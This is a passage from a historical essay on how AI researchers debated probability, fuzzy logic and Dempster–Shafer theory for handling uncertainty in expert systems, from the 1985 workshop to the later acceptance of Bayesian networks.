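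Cheeseman said little about computing time. He acknowledged that a probabilistic program must find and combine every line of reasoning that bears on a hypothesis, whereas a logical program can stop at the first proof. He suggested estimating probabilities by sampling imaginary situations, which resembles the method Shwe and colleagues later used for QMR-DT, but he did not work out how long this would take. Pearl's algorithms answered the objection about computation better than Cheeseman's paper, which mainly addressed the objection about data.

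### The Los Angeles workshop

There are two accounts of how the 1985 workshop began. Parsons says that supporters of probability founded it because they felt the rest of the AI community was not giving them a fair hearing. Anyone who claimed probability was adequate for handling uncertainty met with "a somewhat frosty reception".

The workshop volume, *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Kanal and Lemmer, 1986), gives a milder account in its preface. A panel discussion at a 1984 AI conference in Austin, Texas, had shown how many different ideas people had about uncertainty. John Lemmer wanted the camps to keep talking, and organised the workshop with Cheeseman's help. It took place from 10 to 12 July, according to its proceedings.

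The list of papers in ML Anthology, an online index, fits the editors' account better. Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, argued in his paper that probability was not sufficient, and Shafer presented his alternative to it. Cheeseman, Heckerman and Spiegelhalter also contributed papers. Still, both accounts may be true, since Cheeseman could have wanted a hearing for probability while Lemmer wanted a broader debate.

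Many contributors to the volume worked outside university computer science. Spiegelhalter came from a medical statistics unit in Cambridge, and others came from decision-analysis firms, defence companies and the US Naval Research Laboratory. Some of them had probably learned probability in other fields, where people had never stopped using it. This gives some support to Henrion and colleagues' point that AI researchers lacked exposure to probability.

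Kanal and Lemmer were surprised that so many authors now considered probability the best numerical model of uncertainty, when many in AI had thought it inadequate only a few years earlier. They also reported strong dissent, some of it against any numerical approach. Bhatnagar and Kanal quoted B. Chandrasekaran, another contributor, who argued that people resolve different kinds of uncertainty in different ways and that the "search for normative uncertainty calculi is pointless".

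A separate series of meetings on AI and statistics, AISTATS, had begun in Princeton that April, and the larger national AI conference, held in Philadelphia in 1986, had a section on uncertainty and expert systems.

### The reply from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A woman of 30 might be "young" to degree 0.6, even if everyone knows her exact age.

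In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) argued that probability is not expressive enough to describe statements with vague terms. His example was "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are vague. He asked how a probabilist would represent its meaning and use it to work out how likely it is that Mary is not very young.

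Cheeseman answered by describing a category by a typical member and the usual departures from it. The degree to which something belongs to the category is then the probability that a member would have the features observed. This probability may not be the number Zadeh wanted, because once Mary's age is known, no fact about her remains uncertain, and the only open question is how to use the word "young".

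Hamid Berenji made a similar distinction in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*. "Mary is young" is fuzzy because "young" has no sharp boundary, while "Mary is a teenager" is ambiguous because she could be any of several ages. Berenji thought fuzzy logic was better suited to the first kind of statement and probability to the second. In *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002), Zadeh still held that the two theories complement each other.

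If that is right, Cheeseman was wrong to call fuzzy logic unnecessary, but its defenders had not shown that probability fails at diagnosis. A diagnostic program does not have to decide whether 38.5 degrees is a "high" fever, because it can record the temperature and estimate how common such a reading is in each disease. Fuzzy logic is more useful when the program has to interpret a doctor's vague words.

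### The reply from Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory assigns probabilities to whether the evidence is reliable. It defines belief in an answer as the probability that the evidence is reliable and implies that answer. Belief in an answer and belief in its opposite can therefore add up to less than 1, with the remainder assigned to neither.

Shafer gave the example of Fred, who speaks truthfully 80 per cent of the time and carelessly the rest. Fred says that the streets are slippery. In Shafer's theory this justifies a belief of 0.8 that they are slippery and 0 that they are not. A Bayesian needs two more numbers, the prior probability p that the streets are slippery and the probability q that Fred happens to be right when careless:

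P(slippery | Fred's remark) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / [0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q)]

The second of these can matter a great deal. With a prior of 10 per cent, the posterior is 34 per cent if Fred's careless remarks are right one time in ten, and 84 per cent if they are right nine times in ten. Shafer argued that someone may have no idea how accurate these remarks are. He rejected the reply a Bayesian might make, that the formula still gives the correct probability even if nobody knows its value, because he thought that a probability has to rest on a convincing comparison with a game of chance, and Fred's carelessness may not resemble one.

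Cheeseman disagrees, because he treats ignorance about q as a reason to spread belief evenly over its possible values. Setting q at one half gives a definite posterior of 50 per cent, but that answer depends partly on a number that no evidence supports.

The uncommitted belief causes difficulty when someone has to act. Suppose it is worth staying at home only if the streets are more than 90 per cent likely to be slippery. A belief of 0.8 for and 0 against does not settle whether to stay. Strat observed in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* that Shafer's theory had no formal procedure for making decisions, and he added an assumption to supply one. He proved that the results then match those of a probabilistic analysis that makes the same assumption. This supports Cheeseman's view that a decision ultimately needs a definite probability, although Shafer's method at least keeps the evidence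 separate from the assumption.

Laskey made a related criticism in *Belief in Belief Functions*. She described two situations that would never lead to the same probability model but produce identical belief functions, because the theory leaves out the parts of a problem for which nobody has specified probabilities.

Shafer's theory also had a problem with dependent evidence. Suppose a thermometer that is 99 per cent reliable indicates that the streets are not icy. If its reliability is independent of Fred's, the combined belief is 0.04 that the streets are slippery and 0.95 that they are not. But if Fred tends to notice when the thermometer is broken, and then speaks carelessly 90 per cent of the time, belief in slippery streets falls to 0.005. Shafer accepted that his theory, like the Bayesian one, requires either a judgement that items of evidence are independent or a more complicated model.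 Its advantage in modularity over Bayesian probability was only "a matter of degree".

The statistician Dennis Lindley was not persuaded by either alternative. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he issued the challenge that probability could do anything the other methods could do, and do it better, and he worked through examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions to support it.

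Shafer had predicted in 1985 that Bayesian models and belief functions would each find a niche within a few years. Bayesian models would dominate where a system faced similar conditions again and again, and belief functions would do better with unusual combinations of evidence. The first half of the prediction held up well. Belief functions kept a following among researchers, and Parsons heard papers on them at the 1993 conference. But Neufeld, looking back in 1997, describes how the community had moved from debating the rival formalisms to working mainly on probability and statistics.

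### What the critics said later

The most striking change of mind was Szolovits and Pauker's. Their much-cited 1978 paper had argued that accounting properly for related findings would take far too many probabilities. In 1993, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* invited them to comment on that paper, they wrote that Pearl's work on networks had had "a revolutionary impact on much of AI", and that it had become possible to build medical expert systems on a correct Bayesian model. Their examples included MUNIN, Pathfinder and Cooper's program for disorders that raise blood calcium.

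They still had reservations about the difficulty of exact calculation and about diseases that interact. If one disease raises the level of a substance in the blood and another lowers it, a patient with both may have a normal reading. A program that only links each disease to its usual findings will miss this unless someone describes the combination or the underlying mechanism. Treatment often masks findings in the same way, because doctors give drugs to counteract a disease's effects. In many areas of medicine, nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to model them.

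Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal author, also came to accept Bayesian networks. He wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman, the researcher who had done most to expose the flaws in certainty factors, Shortliffe's own method. They described the method's limitations and concluded that Bayesian networks overcome many of them.

### Why opinion changed back

Szolovits and Pauker credit the change to a better representation, a network with few direct links. Their account carries weight because their own attempt to put probabilities into a network had failed. Henrion and colleagues also point to networks, along with growing awareness of the faults in rule-based methods.

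Faster computers were probably less important. A full probability table doubles in size with each yes-or-no variable, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more variables. Better hardware helped once the algorithms existed, since sampling 40,000 imaginary patients would have been slow on 1960s machines. But it could not have made the approach that critics had rejected practical, and it didn't help a program that had no probabilities to work with.

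The growth in available data came too late to explain the first stage of the revival. In 1993, Szolovits and Pauker were still complaining about the lack of usable clinical data. That year Parsons noted growing interest in building networks from raw data, but also in qualitative methods that avoid eliciting large amounts of numerical information. Neufeld wrote in 1997 that learning models from data had entered the AI mainstream only relatively recently. Data may explain why probability later became so firmly established.

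Disappointment with rules played some part, but it cannot explain why researchers chose probability. Researchers who lost faith in certainty factors could have moved to fuzzy logic or Dempster–Shafer theory, and many did. The disappointment was also far from universal, as Heckerman described certainty factors as the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems even while explaining their flaws. Unlike the other alternatives, networks let researchers keep Bayes' theorem and choose which findings to treat as related.

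### Lessons that later writers have drawn

Later accounts tend to simplify this history. Di Tomaso (2021), in *When Artificial Intelligence embraced uncertainty*, argues that expert systems failed for many reasons, but mainly because their designers did not understand how people reason under uncertainty. In this account, Pearl was the "savior of AI", and his 1988 book quickly won over the field.

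Di Tomaso is right that certainty factors could give strange results and that probability was controversial in AI at the time. But Di Tomaso's main lesson fits the history of medical programs less well. MYCIN's advice matched that of specialists, and the exact values of its certainty factors made little difference. Szolovits and Pauker blamed the limited use of medical programs largely on missing data and the difficulty of fitting the programs into a doctor's day, and better probabilities would have solved neither problem. They also thought that expert systems outside medicine had succeeded when they kept to a narrow subject, so the failure was not general.

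Crediting Pearl alone with the revival of probability also leaves out much of the work. Howard and Matheson had developed influence diagrams, Cooper had analysed networks independently in the early 1980s, and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter had provided a general method of calculation. Grace Solomonoff dates the turning point to 1985, three years before Pearl's book. That date is reasonable for the specialists who met in Los Angeles, many of whom already favoured probability. Other AI researchers took longer. In 1991, Henrion and colleagues wrote that many in the field still considered decision theory intractable and inadequate.
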